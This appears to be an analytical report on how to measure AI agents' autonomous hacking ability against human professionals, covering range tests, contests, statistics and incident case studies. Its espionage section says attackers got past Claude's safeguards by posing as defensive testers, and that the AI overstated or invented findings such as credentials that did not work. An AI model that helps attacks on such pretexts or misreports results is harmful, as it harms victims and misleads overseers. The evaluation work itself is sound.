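| Safeguards off | Raises it, compared with public use |
| No security team or automated incident response | Raises it |
| A setup error that gave the agents extra access | Raises it |
| One Windows security feature switched off for technical reasons | Raises it |
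| Software without updates from September 2026 onwards | Raises it, compared with a fully updated network |
| A narrow goal, with no need to stay hidden or cause damage | Raises it |
| No internet access for the agents | Lowers it |
| A small network with no cloud services, real users or old systems | Could do either |

The most important limitation of the result is that a misconfigured router let the agents reach protected internal services directly. The range's designers meant the agents to break into outward-facing machines first. The agents still had no credentials, but AISI compares their position to that of an attacker who already has a foothold in the network. The test therefore can't show how often the models would break in from outside. The next version of Zero Energy will separately test starts from outside and inside the network.

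Neither the error nor the absence of a security team probably explains the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range. These conditions may have let an attack succeed that would otherwise have failed, but an agent still needed considerable skill to carry it out.

The lack of defenders matters more in longer test runs, because an agent working for 15 hours on a monitored network would give a security team many chances to notice it and shut it out.

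The network's small size could have helped the agents by giving them less to search, or hindered them because there were fewer forgotten machines and careless employees to exploit. The range also had no cloud services, which most organisations depend on.

Thesis9 reports that AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because the models can probably do more than the range required. This is right about the models' ability, since a larger budget or a better scaffold could only help. But 12 of 12 is not a minimum success rate against real companies, because many of the conditions above made the attack easier.

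The rapid progress since The Last Ones is also hard to quantify. AISI first reported a complete attack on that range in April 2026 and tested GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy in November. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder but can't say by how much, and it has not yet tested other developers' models there. The two ranges therefore don't provide a common scale for comparing Mythos Preview with GPT-6.2 Astra.

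**AISI's test did not measure how much the models help a human attacker.** No people attempted Zero Energy, with or without AI, so the test produced a value for A but none for H or HA. Without those values, nobody can use the test to calculate uplift or the residual human contribution. AISI notes that a person steering the agent might have improved its results, but did not test this.

### What 12 successes in 12 runs show

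An agent that sometimes fails can still get a perfect score. If its true success rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of 12 successes in 12 runs is p¹².

| True success rate | Chance of 12 successes in 12 runs |
|---|---|
| 70% | 1% |
| 80% | 7% |
| 90% | 28% |
| 95% | 54% |

An agent that fails one time in ten would therefore get a perfect score more than a quarter of the time. A 95% interval leaves out true rates that are too low to produce the result at least 2.5% of the time. To find the lower end, solve

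p¹² = 0.025

which gives p = 0.025^(1/12), or about 74%. The upper end is 100%, because the agent never failed. This is the *exact* or Clopper–Pearson interval. The simpler formula that many people learn for margins of error would give an interval from 100% to 100%, which is absurd after only 12 runs.

Given the interval, a human could still contribute more than the headline result suggests. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 74%, a skilled person working with it could raise that rate by up to 26 percentage points. The 12 runs rule out a larger increase, but not one of 10 or 20 points.

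More runs would narrow the range of possibilities and would not be expensive at these prices. The costs below assume the median of $168 per run.

| Result | Lower end of the 95% interval | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 74% | $2,000 |
| 36 of 36 | 90% | $6,000 |
| 72 of 72 | 95% | $12,000 |
| 368 of 368 | 99% | $62,000 |

However, even 368 perfect runs would describe only one network. The interval accounts for luck between runs of the same model on the same range with the same settings, but not for differences between Zero Energy and other companies' networks, which probably affect results much more. After the first dozen runs, an evaluator would learn more about the threat by testing a second hardened network than by repeating the first hundreds of times.

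The success rates, 11 of 11 and 12 of 12, also can't show which Astra model is better because their intervals are almost the same. Based on the medians, GPT-6.2 Astra seems faster and cheaper.

### Irregular's tests on real products

Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's cooperation, on real software and hardware instead of a simulated company. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite contains 226 challenges on current, off-the-shelf products. Each has a verifiable goal but no planted flaw or prepared route. Some can be solved with a known flaw, while others require the model to find a new one. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of the 226, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

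| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did about equally well on the Easy, Medium and Hard challenges, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty did not match the model's performance. The newer model improved in all three classes, by far the most on Easy, but left most of the Medium and Hard challenges unsolved.

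No model solved an Elite challenge in this comparison. That is evidence of a limit, but its strength depends on how many Elite challenges there are and whether they can be solved. Irregular doesn't say how many there are. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, GPT-5.6 Sol's 34 solutions imply roughly 200 non-Elite challenges, which leaves at most about 30 Elite ones. Because nobody planted flaws in these products, some may contain none that would achieve the goal. Irregular also publishes no token budget for the suite, so readers can't tell whether the model had stopped making progress or had run out of tokens.

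GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system, a component of a common browser, and an up-to-date mobile device. Irregular is reporting them to the makers. A model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody knew about, so these results are strong evidence that it can do new work on real targets. For the browser challenge, however, Irregular had switched off a protective layer that ordinary users have, so a complete attack would have needed a second flaw to get past that layer.

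Irregular concludes that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". AISI found that the same model defeated a hardened network in every completed run. Both findings can be true because the targets differ. A company network combines many products and settings, and an attacker needs only one workable path through them. Irregular's challenges usually give the model a single product to attack, so it can't get around a strong defence by attacking something else. A model that fails against the best-protected products may therefore still take over a network that contains them.

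## Comparing agents with professionals on the same targets

An agent's success rate depends so much on the target that comparing the agent with people requires having them attack the same targets under the same conditions. Many claims about human-level hacking lack this comparison. According to Happe and colleagues, the company XBOW reported success rates as high as 84.62% for its commercial agent on its own benchmarks. In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 30 web hacking challenges from an XBOW benchmark. The best agents solved 19, or 63%, which the researchers call below human level. The researchers had solved all 30 by hand, which shows that people can solve the challenges, but not how many a professional would solve in the 5 to 15 minutes these agents averaged per run.

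### What has to be equal

| Condition | How an unequal comparison misleads |
|---|---|
| Time | A person with ten hours has far more chances than an agent that stops after twenty minutes |
| Tools | A person with a web browser can use pages that an agent limited to text commands can't |
| Information | Anyone who has studied the network beforehand starts ahead, as does an agent whose prompt names a weakness |
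| Scoring | A rule that ignores false reports favours whoever submits the most |
| Incentives | People on flat pay may do only what the contract asks, while an agent continues until it or its software stops |

Two contests in March 2025 show how much these conditions affect the result. Palisade Research arranged for AI agents to compete against human teams in both. Petrov and Volkov (2025) report in *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* that four of the seven agents in the first contest solved 19 of its 20 challenges. The best agent ranked 20th, in the top 5% of registered teams and the top 13% of teams that solved at least one challenge. In the second contest, the best agent solved 20 of 62 challenges and ranked 859th, in about the top 10% of registered teams and the top 21% of those that solved at least one challenge.

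Palisade's own version of Claude Code solved 19 challenges in the first contest and only 5 in the second. The first consisted of cryptography and reverse engineering challenges that agents could solve without contacting another machine. About two thirds of the challenges in the second required agents to contact other machines, and Palisade hadn't built its software for that. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) reports similar results from other contests that year, where Claude often placed in the top 25% but did worse than the best human teams on the hardest challenges.

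Contest rankings have since become a worse measure of what people can do without AI. In *ritsec 2026*, a contest organiser reports that many players believe nobody could place well in one 2026 qualifier without some use of language models. Another contest that year offered a scoreboard for teams that used them little, but relied on teams to monitor their own use. An agent's rank on such a leaderboard compares it with an unknown mixture of people with and without AI.

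### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS

In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested ten security professionals, six existing AI agents and a new agent, ARTEMIS, on a live university computer science network of about 8,000 machines. In ARTEMIS, a supervising model assigns work to sub-agents, and a separate module tries to reproduce each finding before submitting it. They presented the study at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2026.

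People and agents worked from the same type of virtual machine. The researchers asked each professional for at least ten hours of work and paid each a flat $2,000. They counted only the first ten of ARTEMIS's 16 hours in the comparison. The conditions still weren't quite equal, because the professional who won had studied the network from outside before receiving the machine. The university's IT staff also knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally block, so neither people nor agents faced realistic defences.

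ARTEMIS ran in two versions. One used GPT-5 throughout, and the other combined several models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Participant | Valid findings | Share of reports that were valid | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 | 1 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | 9 | 82% | 95.2 | 2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 | 3 |
| Third-best professional | 13 | 100% | 85.8 | 4 |
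| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | 6 | 55% | 53.2 | 7 |
| Codex, an OpenAI agent, with GPT-5 | 4 | 57% | 38.6 | 11 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 | 13 |

The mixed-model version of ARTEMIS beat nine of the ten professionals. Testing only the existing agents would have led to the opposite conclusion. Two of those six agents refused the task and a third stalled early, so all three scored nothing. The refusals are weak evidence about the agents' ability, since ARTEMIS used the same models and never refused.

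GPT-5 ranked seventh with the ARTEMIS scaffold, eleventh with Codex and last with CyAgent, the agent from the Cybench project. But on Cybench's isolated challenges, it solved 48.6% with ARTEMIS and 45.9% with CyAgent, a difference Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A better scaffold seems to help most on long, open-ended work, so a comparison on short challenges can miss much of its effect.

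ARTEMIS had trouble with graphical interfaces. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw in a system controlled through a web page, while ARTEMIS reported minor problems in the same system and moved on. It also raised false alarms, such as reporting successful logins when the server had only sent it back to the login page. But working through text commands helped both versions of ARTEMIS break into an old server that the professionals gave up on because their browsers would not load its page.

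Lin and colleagues ran each version of ARTEMIS once and acknowledge that their samples are too small for meaningful statistical tests. The mixed-model version could have ranked first or fifth in a second run.

### How the scoring shaped the ranking

Each valid finding earned between 1 and 8 points for severity, plus points for technical complexity:

- D + E if the participant exploited the flaw
- D − 0.2E if the participant only confirmed that it existed

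D is the difficulty of detecting the flaw, and E is the difficulty of exploiting it. A flaw with D = 2 and E = 8 therefore earned 10 complexity points if exploited, but only 0.4 if confirmed.

This rule kept the professional with the highest severity total out of first place. That person scored 64 points for severity against the winner's 44, but earned few points for complexity and came fourth. On severity alone, the winner would have come fourth and the mixed-model version of ARTEMIS would still have come second. ARTEMIS would have come third on complexity alone or on the number of valid findings, so its high rank doesn't depend on how the formula weights these measures.

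Its exact position depends on how the formula treats rejected reports, which carried no penalty. Deducting 3 points for each would have moved the mixed-model version from second to third and the GPT-5 version from seventh to tenth. That deduction is fairly mild, since the mixed-model version earned almost 11 points per valid finding. A client who has to investigate every report might want a larger deduction, while a criminal might want none, because a false lead only wastes their time unless it alerts someone.

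A criminal might also care little about the total, because they may need only one way in. Finding many flaws raises a participant's place in the published ranking, but that matters more to the university. All ten professionals found at least one critical flaw that gave them system or administrator access, and both versions of ARTEMIS found critical flaws too. A test that measured only whether someone could take control of any machine on the network would have separated hardly anyone.

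### Cost and parallel running

The version of ARTEMIS that came second cost $59 an hour, almost the same as the $60 that Lin and colleagues give for a professional, based on average US pay. The version they compare with the professional cost $18 an hour but came seventh.

Dividing ten hours' cost by the number of valid findings gives a fairer comparison:

| | Cost per hour | Valid findings | Cost per valid finding |
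|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 | $18 | 6 | $30 |
| ARTEMIS, mixed models | $59 | 9 | $66 |
| Average of the ten professionals | $60 | 6.9 | $87 |

Both versions cost less per valid finding than the professionals, but this measure counts trivial and critical findings equally and leaves out supervision. A member of the research team watched the agents at all times and could stop them. If a supervisor earning $60 an hour watched one GPT-5 agent, each valid finding would cost about $130, more than a professional's. If the supervisor could watch two agents at once, the cost would fall to about $80. A criminal who doesn't mind damaging the target could avoid this expense by leaving the agents unsupervised.

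An agent and a professional can also do different amounts of work in the same number of hours. ARTEMIS ran almost three sub-agents at a time on average, and eight at its peak. When a scan revealed something promising, it could send a sub-agent to investigate immediately, whereas one of the best professionals noted a vulnerable server and never went back to it. An evaluator comparing skill might equalise total working time, but a threat estimate should include the advantage of working in parallel, because attackers can start another agent far more quickly than they can recruit another expert.

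However, extra copies of one agent may keep finding the same flaws. In the ARTEMIS study, most flaws were each found by only one or two people, so each additional professional tended to contribute something new. In *Beyond Automation*, 20 penetration testers who all used the same AI agent found 104 distinct weaknesses between them, while 20 testers without AI found 62. Yet the group without AI found 16 that the other group missed, and 11 of those were rated high or critical. An attacker who runs a hundred copies of an agent may therefore gain much less than a hundred times as much as from one copy.

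### Assisted people and agents at a live contest

The ARTEMIS study compared an agent with people who had no agent of their own. *From Assistance to Autonomy*, by Tang and colleagues, studied a university contest in which people worked with an AI assistant and the same models also worked alone, but no group was assigned to work without AI. Of the 41 human participants, 34 were undergraduates and only three counted as security experts.

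The best of the 12 combinations of four agent designs and three Claude models scored 4,900 of 7,700 points in about four hours of running time and would have come second. Two others would have come third and fifth. With occasional guidance from its developers, the best agent scored 5,700, ahead of every human team.

Several conditions favoured the agents. They had up to three attempts at each challenge, though each attempt had a spending limit. Claude Code's result came from the best of six prompts, and the developers of the best agent ran it themselves on a much more powerful computer than the others used. The agents might have ranked somewhat lower if each had made one attempt with a prompt chosen beforehand.

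Among the human participants, experience with AI partly made up for limited security skill. Of those with little security expertise but plenty of AI experience, 91% solved more than one challenge, compared with 15% of those with little of either. Only one of the three people with security expertise but little AI experience solved more than one. These groups are small. The study also measured AI experience by how many security challenges people said they had solved with AI, so the measure includes some hacking practice and probably makes AI skill look more useful than it is by itself.

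Before the contest, most participants expected to work with the assistant by trial and error, but during it they most often handed over the whole challenge. Tang and colleagues report that teams delegated larger tasks as the contest went on, but this was mainly true of weaker teams and people with less AI experience, who began with specific questions and later asked the assistant what to try next. Stronger teams handed over whole challenges early, then divided the remaining ones into smaller tasks and did more of the thinking themselves.

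The stronger teams' approach makes sense if the AI can solve the easy challenges alone and people contribute most to the harder ones. Five of the 17 challenges went unsolved by all 12 agents, but human teams solved two of them. One of those two was a reverse engineering challenge that the best agent also solved once its developers helped. An average over all 17 challenges would hide how much people contributed to the few that agents couldn't solve alone.

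### An unaided expert is the wrong standard for replacement

The three main studies cover different parts of the comparison:

| Study | People without AI | People with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ten professionals | Not tested | One run of each ARTEMIS version |
| Tang and colleagues | No assigned group | Mostly students, using a chat assistant | 12 agent and model combinations |
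| *Beyond Automation* | 20 penetration testers | 20 penetration testers | One run |

An agent that matches an unaided professional performs as well as professionals did before they had agents. To replace a professional today, it has to do about as well alone as the professional does when using it.

If the agent alone and the unaided expert have the same success rate, then A = H, and

HA − H = HA − A

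When an agent and an unaided expert succeed equally often, uplift and residual human contribution are equal, but an experiment that tests the two only separately doesn't measure either. If each succeeds 60% of the time, the expert working with the agent might also succeed 60% of the time, and the expert would add nothing. The pair might instead succeed 95% of the time, and the expert would add 35 percentage points.

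Outperforming an expert doesn't show that an agent can replace human operators either. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time, compared with the expert's 60%, could still reach 95% with the expert's help. Supervised contests such as NeuroGrid lack a different part of the comparison because they don't include agents working alone.

Combining lists of findings from the ARTEMIS data gives one indication of what a professional would have added. Judging by their titles, six of the mixed-model version's nine valid findings are not among the winner's 13, so the two together would have had at least 19, ten more than the agent alone. The two versions of ARTEMIS together would have had only 12 to 15. On that network, adding the best professional would have produced more new findings than adding a second agent, though the professional would have cost more than the GPT-5 version. The winner was the best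 of ten people and had a head start, so an average professional would probably have added less.

In a follow-up experiment, the researchers gave the GPT-5 version of the agent hints about four flaws that people had found and it had missed. It found each flaw in at least one run. It succeeded in 7 of 12 runs with the three most detailed levels of hint, compared with 1 of 8 with the two vaguest. The agent could often carry out an attack once someone had told it where to look. A professional might give it similar hints, but the researchers already knew the answers, so a real partner would probably help less than the experiment suggests.

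A direct test would give the agent to a randomly chosen half of the professionals and also run it alone many times, with the same hours and scoring throughout. *Beyond Automation* comes closest, but it ran the agent alone only once. Even with complete results, researchers would need a statistical test to decide whether the remaining difference is small enough to count as replacement.

### What newer models have probably overtaken

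ARTEMIS, the contest agents, and Bouchari and colleagues' agents all used models from 2025, so their failures are poor evidence about the limits of AI in late 2026. Models have since taken over a hardened network without human help. Happe and colleagues describe prototypes that had already matched junior penetration testers in 2025. An agent built on a current model would very probably do better than ARTEMIS did against the same ten unaided professionals.

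The cost figures are out of date too. Based on its median cost and time on Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $11 an hour, compared with $59 for the ARTEMIS version that came second. The targets differ, so these rates are for different work, but they make it hard to argue that strong agents cost as much as professionals.

Newer models probably have less difficulty with graphical interfaces, as Lin and colleagues expected, but measuring the improvement would require repeating the test on the same systems. It is less certain that newer models raise fewer false alarms. In *Beyond Automation*, reviewers rejected 25.5% of the findings submitted by people with AI and about 19% of those from people without it. That study used a cheaper model than the best available, so the strongest agents may do better.

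Experienced people may still matter on real targets. *CTFs in the AI Era* (Include Security, April 2026) argues that contest challenges are especially well suited to language models and that professional assessments still require experienced guidance. Include Security sells such assessments, and stronger models have appeared since. But even if a newer agent beat unaided professionals, that wouldn't refute the argument, which is about what experts add when they use the agent.

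## Measuring how much human work remains

The residual human contribution measures how much people raise an agent's success rate, but not what they did or whether it took skill, so evaluators have to record those separately. This includes systems that researchers or companies call "autonomous", because people still do some of the work in most of them.

### What people may still do

| Human task | How a test can leave it out of account |
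|---|---|
| Choosing the target | The evaluator picks a target that someone can break into |
| Obtaining first access | The agent starts inside the network or, as on Zero Energy, with more access than the designers intended |
| Writing the prompt | The evaluator reports the result but not how much the prompt revealed |
| Restarting stuck runs | Staff treat this as maintenance and may not report it, though RAND did |
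| Approving steps | The evaluator approves everything in advance |
| Judging results | A flag confirms success, so nobody has to judge |
| Using what was taken | The test ends before anyone reads, sells or exploits it |

An agent's performance can count as autonomous even if a person supplies the goal and the starting conditions, which can include choosing the target, obtaining first access and writing the prompt. It isn't autonomous if a person restarts runs, approves steps or judges results along the way, so a strict evaluator counts that work as assistance. An agent could therefore succeed in every run of an autonomous test and still depend on people before and after the part that the test covers.

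Judging results is a part of the human work that is easy to overlook. In Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges*, agents without a flag to confirm success tended to report false positives and exaggerate minor findings. A flag also gave them a reason to continue after partial progress. Because CTF challenges supply a flag, an agent's success rate on them doesn't measure whether someone would have to check its claims in a real attack.

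### A log of interventions

Evaluators could measure human work with a log that has one entry for each time a person acts, including before the agent starts and after it stops. Each entry would record the type of intervention, the minutes it took, the skill it required and whether the run would have failed without it. Part of an invented log for a ten-hour run might look like this:

| Intervention | Minutes | Skill required | Would the run have failed without it? |
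|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted a frozen program | 1 | None | Yes, but a timer could have done it |
| Approved the next stage | 3 | None, since the operator approved every request | No |
| Moved the agent from a dead end to another system | 4 | Expert | Probably |
| Rejected a false report of success | 10 | Technical user | Yes |

People worked for 18 minutes here, but only 4 of those minutes required an expert.

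The last column is the hardest to fill in, because people who intervene tend to believe their help mattered. Evaluators can check by saving the state of the agent and the target just before the intervention, then continuing from that point many times with the help and many times without it. If 8 of 10 continuations succeed with the expert's advice and 2 of 10 without it, the advice almost certainly helped, since chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2% of the time. Novices could take over from the same saved point to test whether the intervention required an expert.

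Removing interventions one at a time can still mislead evaluators. If either of two hints would have been enough, the agent still succeeds when one is removed and fails only when both are. Evaluators should therefore also repeat the whole run without any help.

*Watching Agents Work* provides some evidence about where brief help might matter. Koyalwar, a researcher at the security company ProjectDiscovery, had AI models try to hack practice websites, then read the logs of 54 failed runs. The model failed to find the flaw in only one of them. In 46, it attacked the right flaw but could not finish. In one run, the model worked out the entire attack but failed because one character was badly encoded. An expert watching that run could have corrected the mistake in seconds, and the log would have shown a tiny intervention that decided the outcome.

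Evaluators can also use logs to correct the agent's score. In the same study, half of the successes did not follow the route the challenge's author intended, and some required no attack at all.

### Why the share of automated steps misleads

Companies and commentators often describe autonomy as the share of an operation that AI carried out. That share can be very high even when the operation still depends on a person. Suppose an agent carries out 19 of 20 steps but can't do the other one, which is required. The operation is 95% automated, but the agent never succeeds alone, so the entire success rate that people and the agent achieve together counts as residual human contribution.

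Conversely, an operation can be only 50% automated and have a residual of zero if people carry out half of the steps because they like to stay in control, even though the agent could do those steps equally well.

The share also depends on what counts as a step. Suppose an agent scans 1,000 machines and a person then decides which one to attack. AI did 50% of the operation if the whole scan counts as one step, but 99.9% if each machine scanned counts as one.

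A share of working time is more useful because it shows how many operations a team can run. If AI takes over 80% of the hours people would otherwise spend on an operation, the same staff can run five times as many operations. At 90% they can run ten times as many, so the step from 80% to 90% doubles the number. But if some of the remaining work is essential, no operation can run without staff.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

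The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work independently, while people contributed 10–20% of the total effort. Anthropic's shorter post about the case puts the number of critical human decisions at "perhaps 4-6" per hacking campaign.

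The human operators chose the targets and built the software that divided each attack into tasks for several copies of Claude. They got past the model's safeguards by pretending the work was defensive testing. During the attacks, they approved the move from exploring a network to attacking it, the use of stolen login credentials, and the final choice of data to take. Afterwards they seem to have handed their access to other teams.

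Anthropic gives working times for two parts of the operation:

| Part of the operation | AI's time | Human's time |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a weakness | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
| Extracting data from a database | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

If the shorter times are paired with each other, and the longer times with each other, people account for about 3–5% of the combined time. That is well below Anthropic's estimate of 10–20% for the whole effort. Both figures could be right, because the examples leave out work such as choosing targets and building the software.

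Neither figure shows whether the AI needed the people. That depends partly on how often the operators rejected bad plans, which Anthropic doesn't report. If they accepted everything, their approval was a formality. The AI also overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, claiming to have obtained credentials that didn't work. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Software could catch some of these errors, because a false credential fails as soon as the agent tries it. Recognising that a supposedly secret document is already public would be harder to automate.

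The 80–90% estimate is uncertain. Anthropic inferred it from the campaign's pace, the volume of requests and the pattern of activity, and argues that no human team could have worked so fast. The speed is good evidence that people weren't typing each command, but ordinary software can also send requests quickly, and the attackers' own software managed the sequence of tasks. Human work done without Claude wouldn't appear in Anthropic's records. Anthropic also corrected the peak speed the day after publishing its shorter post, from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

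Several security researchers doubted the account. Murray (2025) objected in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, the technical traces other organisations use to check whether the same attackers have hit them. Kevin Beaumont made the same complaint, according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, and Daniel Card dismissed the announcement as marketing. In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group questioned how attackers could get so much more out of the models than everyone else.

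The missing indicators are a serious gap because outsiders can't confirm the attacks without them. But the indicators probably wouldn't show how much of the work the AI did, since traces on a victim's network rarely reveal whether a person or an agent chose each command. To measure that, outsiders would need the timed record of requests and approvals, which is close to the log described above.

Tentler's objection has weakened since 2025. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents available by April 2026 could complete whole practice attacks with simple prompts. This makes a high AI share of the work more believable in general, but it can't confirm the figure for a campaign that used earlier models.

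Murray also suggests that the AI's unreliability may explain why the attackers succeeded against so few targets. That is possible, but nobody knows how many of the 30 organisations the group would have broken into without AI, or how many the AI would have broken into without the group. The campaign therefore provides a rough value for HA but none for H or A.

Later writers have sometimes treated the high share as full autonomy. *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations* (Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues, 2026) calls the campaign the first documented autonomous cyberattack. It also says Anthropic reported a "fully automated" attack "with limited human intervention", although an attack that needs human intervention isn't fully automated.

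### Telling the agent where to look

The person who chooses a target may contribute a lot even if the agent does everything afterwards. Wiz's *AI Agents vs Humans*, a January 2026 study with Irregular, tested this by changing how precisely the prompt directed the agent. The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on ten practice websites they had built with flaws based on real incidents. An experienced penetration tester had first solved all ten to confirm that they were fair.

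When the prompt pointed to a single website, every model solved the same nine of the ten challenges. On three of those, they succeeded in only 30–60% of runs. The researchers still counted these as solved because an attacker could cheaply try again.

In the broad test, the researchers gave the agents the domain that hosted all the challenges and let them decide where to look. Irregular reports that performance "dropped noticeably". The agents no longer solved all nine, and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. Irregular doesn't publish a success rate, so the size of the drop is uncertain. The agents jumped between websites and often failed to follow up promising leads, while the human tester concentrated on them.

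Judging by cost, human direction seems to have been worth little for flaws that the agents could find without it. Successes in the broad test still cost less than $10 each, so pointing the agent at the right website saved at most about $6. At $60 an hour, that pays for six minutes of an expert's time. Direction was worth more for flaws that the agents missed without it.

The researchers also tried an agent on a real security incident. They gave it three locations from an initial scan and asked it to find how the attacker had got in. It spent an hour and about 500 actions on those locations without success. A human investigator then searched more widely and found the entry point within about five minutes.

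The investigator seems to have supplied judgement that the agent lacked, but this is one case and the comparison wasn't equal. The investigator had already watched the agent fail, and had a list of possible locations nearly six times as long as the agent's. The starting information the researchers gave the agent may also have made its search too narrow. An intervention log should therefore also record human input that makes the agent perform worse, including a bad prompt.

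These results describe models from mid-to-late 2025, and Irregular notes that later models went further. In Koyalwar's study, which used newer models and a minimal prompt, one group of four open-weight models together solved 52 of 54 websites, and the best single model solved 45. But each run targeted only one website, so this is evidence of progress on directed tasks, not broad ones. The Zero Energy results are more relevant because those agents had to find their own way through a network, although it was a small one. Repeating the broad test with current models would show how much the human contribution has shrunk.

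### A statistical test for replacement

Evaluators can use an intervention log to see which human actions matter. To conclude that people add little overall, they need to compare the human working with the AI (HA) against the AI alone (A) and rule out a large difference with a *non-inferiority test*.

The evaluator first chooses a margin, the largest human advantage that would not matter for the decision. The question is then whether the data exclude an advantage bigger than that. With a one-sided 5% test, the evaluator concludes that the agent has replaced people on the task if

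(HA − A) + 1.645 × √(HA(1 − HA)/n + A(1 − A)/n) < margin

Here n is the number of attempts in each group. The square root is the standard error of the difference, and the left side is the largest human advantage reasonably compatible with the data.

Suppose experts working with an agent succeed in 17 of 20 attempts, and the agent alone succeeds in 16 of 20. The difference is 5 percentage points, but its standard error is 12 points, so a rough 95% interval runs from −19 to +29. The experts could be making the agent much worse or much better, so the result doesn't show whether they help.

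More attempts narrow the range. The table applies a 10-point margin to four invented results. It gives 90% intervals because their upper ends match a one-sided 5% test.

| Experts with the agent | Agent alone | Difference | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 5 points | −15 to 25 | Unsettled |
| 162 of 200 | 158 of 200 | 2 points | −5 to 9 | The agent has replaced the experts |
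| 170 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 10 points | 3 to 17 | Experts add something, but perhaps too little to matter |
| 188 of 200 | 150 of 200 | 19 points | 13 to 25 | Experts still matter |

An evaluator can work out beforehand how many attempts to plan for. If both success rates are near 80% and people truly add nothing, the number needed in each group for 80% power is

n = (1.645 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 0.10² ≈ 198

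That is ten times as many attempts as in the example. To show that people add less than 10 points, the evaluator needs about 310 attempts per group if people truly add 2 points, and about 790 if they truly add 5. Halving the margin to 5 points also raises the requirement to about 790 attempts per group, even if people add nothing.

At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on Zero Energy, 198 agent runs would cost about $33,000. If each expert attempt took an eight-hour day at $60 an hour, 198 attempts would cost about $95,000 in pay, plus any charges for the AI. A developer or government could afford this, though finding the experts might be harder. With 1,000 agent runs, about 110 expert attempts would be enough.

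These calculations assume that attempts are independent, which they won't be if the same experts make many of them. If 20 experts make ten attempts each, and the correlation between one expert's attempts is 0.2, their 200 attempts provide as much information as about 71 independent ones. The experts would also need an unfamiliar target each time, or they would start later attempts with knowledge that the agent doesn't have.

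The choice of margin affects the answer as much as the data do. A margin of 10 points may be reasonable when the agent succeeds 80% of the time, but not when it succeeds 4% of the time. Human help that raised the success rate from 4% to 12% would triple the number of successful attacks and still fall within the margin. If the agent truly succeeds 95% of the time, people can't add 10 points, so the agent would pass however much they helped. In that case, evaluators could test whether human help halves the failure rate. Evaluators should fix the margin before seeing the results, because afterwards they can usually pick one that gives the answer they prefer.

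### Why incidents can't replace trials

Real attacks involve motivated criminals and working defences, which most trials lack. One well-documented attack could show that an agent can succeed without human help, but even many incidents can't provide the success rates in the test above.

Investigators usually reconstruct an attack from partial evidence, such as files left on a victim's computer or one company's account records. This evidence may show what happened on the network without showing whether a person or an AI decided on it. An AI company can see how attackers used its own models, but not how they used a competitor's model or a downloaded one. Anthropic acknowledges that it could see only the use of Claude in the espionage campaign.

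Known cases are also a biased sample. Suppose 50 attackers let a model work almost alone and another 50 direct it closely. If the company detects 60% of the first group from their unusual request speeds but only 20% of the second, it finds 30 highly automated attacks and 10 closely directed ones. Three quarters of the known cases are then highly automated, although the true share is half. The bias could also run the other way if the most capable agents avoid detection. Successful attacks that nobody notices are missing from the evidence, and failed attempts often go unreported.

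### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. US authorities blamed a North Korean group called TraderTraitor (Greig 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*), and North Korea denied it.

People began to blame AI before Binance had explained the theft. The next day, a commentator warned of a coming "bloodbath of AI hacking" (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*). Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, then said that AI was making hacking "so much easier now". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026) treated this as an explanation of the theft, though the quoted remark is about hacking in general. *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* (Constantin, 2026) reports that security experts thought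 the attackers might have used AI to research targets and deceive employees. Despite its headline, the article makes clear that nobody had confirmed this.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes Binance's own report, which set out five months of preparation. In June, an engineer downloaded a developer tool the attackers had tampered with. In September, a fake recruiter approached another engineer, put him through several rounds of interviews, including a video call, and then sent him a coding test that contained malicious software. On 20 October, the attackers used the second engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to gain control of two more developers' systems. Nine days later, they ran the script that emptied the wallets.

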